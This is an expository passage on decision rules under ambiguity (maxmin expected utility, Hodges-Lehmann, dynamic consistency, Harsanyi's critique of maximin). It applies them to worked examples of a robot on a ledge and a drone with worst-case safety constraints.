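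*Maxmin expected utility*, the rule that Gilboa and Schmeidler propose, values each option at its lowest expected utility over an ambiguity set. If urn B could hold between 40 and 60 black balls, a bet on either colour has a guaranteed winning chance of only 40%, compared with 50% for urn A. Tossing a fair coin to choose the colour gives a winning chance of exactly 50% whatever urn B contains, so under this rule the mixture is better than either bet. Independence rules out preferring the mixture to both bets. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require independence only for mixtures with an option whose value does not depend on the unknown facts, and they keep continuity. Strict priority instead keeps independence and gives up continuity.

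Maxmin does not reproduce the safety constraint either. Suppose q can be anything up to three in a million and the penalty for a fall is 1 million. Standing at position 2 then has a guaranteed value of 33.0. The robot can do better by stepping back and forth between positions 2 and 3, where a fall requires two gusts in a row. Starting from position 4, this gives 41.8, about twice the best safe return.

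The mixed problem uses only the distribution p for reward and every distribution on D for safety. Hodges and Lehmann (1952) proposed something similar in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*. They minimise the average risk under a guessed distribution, but only among procedures whose maximum risk exceeds the lowest achievable maximum by at most a given amount.

Their proposal applies to the drone's three routes if rewards replace risks. The street has the highest minimum reward, 3. If the designer accepts a minimum up to 5 lower, the river qualifies, and its average of 7.0 is higher than the street's 3.9. The rooftops qualify only if the designer accepts a minimum 18 lower. Hodges and Lehmann average and limit the same quantity, whereas the mixed problem averages reward and limits failure.

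### Plans that survive new information

A person with a set of distributions may make a plan and later want to abandon it, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, show this with an urn like Iyengar's, with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green, of which between 15 and 45 are blue. As before, the person first learns only whether the drawn ball is green. The table gives the guaranteed chance of winning each of two bets:

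| | Blue or green wins | Red or green wins |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| After learning that the ball is not green | 1/3 | 2/5 |
| After learning that the ball is green | 1 | 1 |
| Before the draw, with a rectangular set | 4/9 | 1/2 |

A maxmin decision-maker at first prefers blue or green. But whatever they learn, they will then consider red or green at least as good, and strictly better if the ball is not green. They could have predicted this before the draw, so their preferences are not *dynamically consistent*.

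Epstein and Schneider prove that maxmin preferences are dynamically consistent exactly when the set of distributions is rectangular and the person updates every distribution in it by Bayes' rule. Robust Markov decision processes rely on the same rectangularity property. Enlarging the set to make it rectangular removes the reversal here, but the person then prefers to bet on red or green from the start, which contradicts the choice people usually make. Epstein and Schneider conclude that consistency can be problematic in cases like this one, but is natural where beliefs concern only the next step.

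The safety game is of the second kind, because the opponent may choose any disturbance in D at each step, whatever it chose before. As long as D and p stay the same, a policy that solves the mixed problem at the start still solves it later. Limits on the probability of failure over a whole run generally don't have this property. The robot whose limit allowed four trips to position 2 would plan four more if it recalculated its risk from scratch afterwards.

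### The worst case as a specification

An engineer who rates a lift for 800 kilograms does not expect every load to weigh that much. Likewise, p contains all of a designer's beliefs about the disturbance, while D is part of a promise about what the machine will withstand. On this view, p and D are not conflicting beliefs, because D is not a belief.

Oh and colleagues defend the combination partly on these grounds. They argue that a clear range of conditions in which the system never fails supports deployment, auditing and public trust. They add that engineers need to compute the filter only once for any number of tasks, as long as the dynamics and the failure set stay the same.

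An inspector can also test a worst-case promise more directly than a small probability. If a drone hits a wall and its records show that every disturbance was in D, the promise was false. One crash cannot refute a claim that crashes happen less than once in a billion flight hours. To support that claim at 95% confidence with flight data alone, an operator would need about three billion crash-free hours.

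A designer who takes this view must sometimes keep the promise even when they estimate that breaking it would have a higher expected value. They also have to explain why the promise covers these disturbances and not others.

### Remote possibilities

The economist John Harsanyi attacked the maximin rule in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), a review of John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. He imagines someone in New York with two job offers, a dull, badly paid one nearby and an excellent one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash. Someone following maximin compares only the worst outcome of each choice, here death and a dull job, and so takes the dull job however unlikely a crash is. By the same reasoning, they could never cross a street, because a car might hit them.

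Suppose the person values death at 0, life with the dull job at 0.99 and life with the excellent job at 1. Taking the flight then maximizes expected utility whenever the chance of a crash is below 1%. Harsanyi considers it extremely irrational to let unlikely events decide everything, and says this violates a continuity requirement. He thinks maximin is reasonable only when it leads to nearly the same choices as maximizing expected utility.

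This objection applies fully to strict priority, since the flight adds some chance of death. It is weaker against maxmin expected utility, which recommends the flight if every distribution in the set puts the probability of a crash below 1%. The mixed problem would exclude the flight if crashes were in D.

A defender can leave crashes out of D, but only because they are rare, so the choice of D still depends on probability. The cutoff is also abrupt, since one event counts in full while another that is only slightly less likely doesn't count at all.

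The designer could use expected utility to decide whether to include gusts in D. On the ledge, including them reduces the best return starting at position 4 from 53.3 to about 20. Leaving them out lets the robot stand at position 2, with an expected penalty of about 7.3qC for small q. Including them is therefore worthwhile if qC is above about 4.6. If the gust probability is one in a million, the penalty for a fall would have to exceed about 4.6 million to justify including them.

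This way, people weigh the probabilities once, when they have time to collect data and can be held responsible, and the machine does not have to estimate tiny probabilities while it runs. The drawback is that D offers only two options here. If q is one in a million and C is 10 million, the robot gets 20 if D includes gusts and about −20 if it does not. Stepping back and forth between positions 2 and 3 would give it 41.8, but the designer can get that behaviour only by leaving gusts out of D and putting the penalty into the reward.

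### Where the rules recommend different actions

Suppose again that the robot has met no gust in a million steps, that a fall costs 1 million, and that D includes gusts. One designer estimates the gust probability at one in a million. Another uses the observed frequency, which is zero. A robot that starts at position 4 then behaves as follows:

| Rule | Estimate of one in a million | Estimate of zero |
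|---|---|---|
| Expected return with the penalty | stands at 2 | stands at 2 |
| Maxmin, for any q up to three in a million | alternates between 2 and 3 | alternates between 2 and 3 |
| Strict priority | stands at 4 | stands at 2 |
| Worst-case constraint | stands at 4 | stands at 4 |

If the robot doesn't fall, its return from position 4 is about 53 for standing at 2, 42 for alternating and 20 for standing at 4. A higher penalty can remove some of the differences. With a penalty of 10 million, a robot that maximises expected return also alternates if the estimate is one in a million. It would stand at position 4, like the constrained robot, only if the penalty were more than a billion billion.

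The rules also differ for a robot that starts at position 2. No policy satisfies the worst-case constraint there, so the constraint cannot be used to choose between policies. With the estimate of one in a million, the robot moves to safety permanently under strict priority, while under maxmin it moves to position 3 and then back again.
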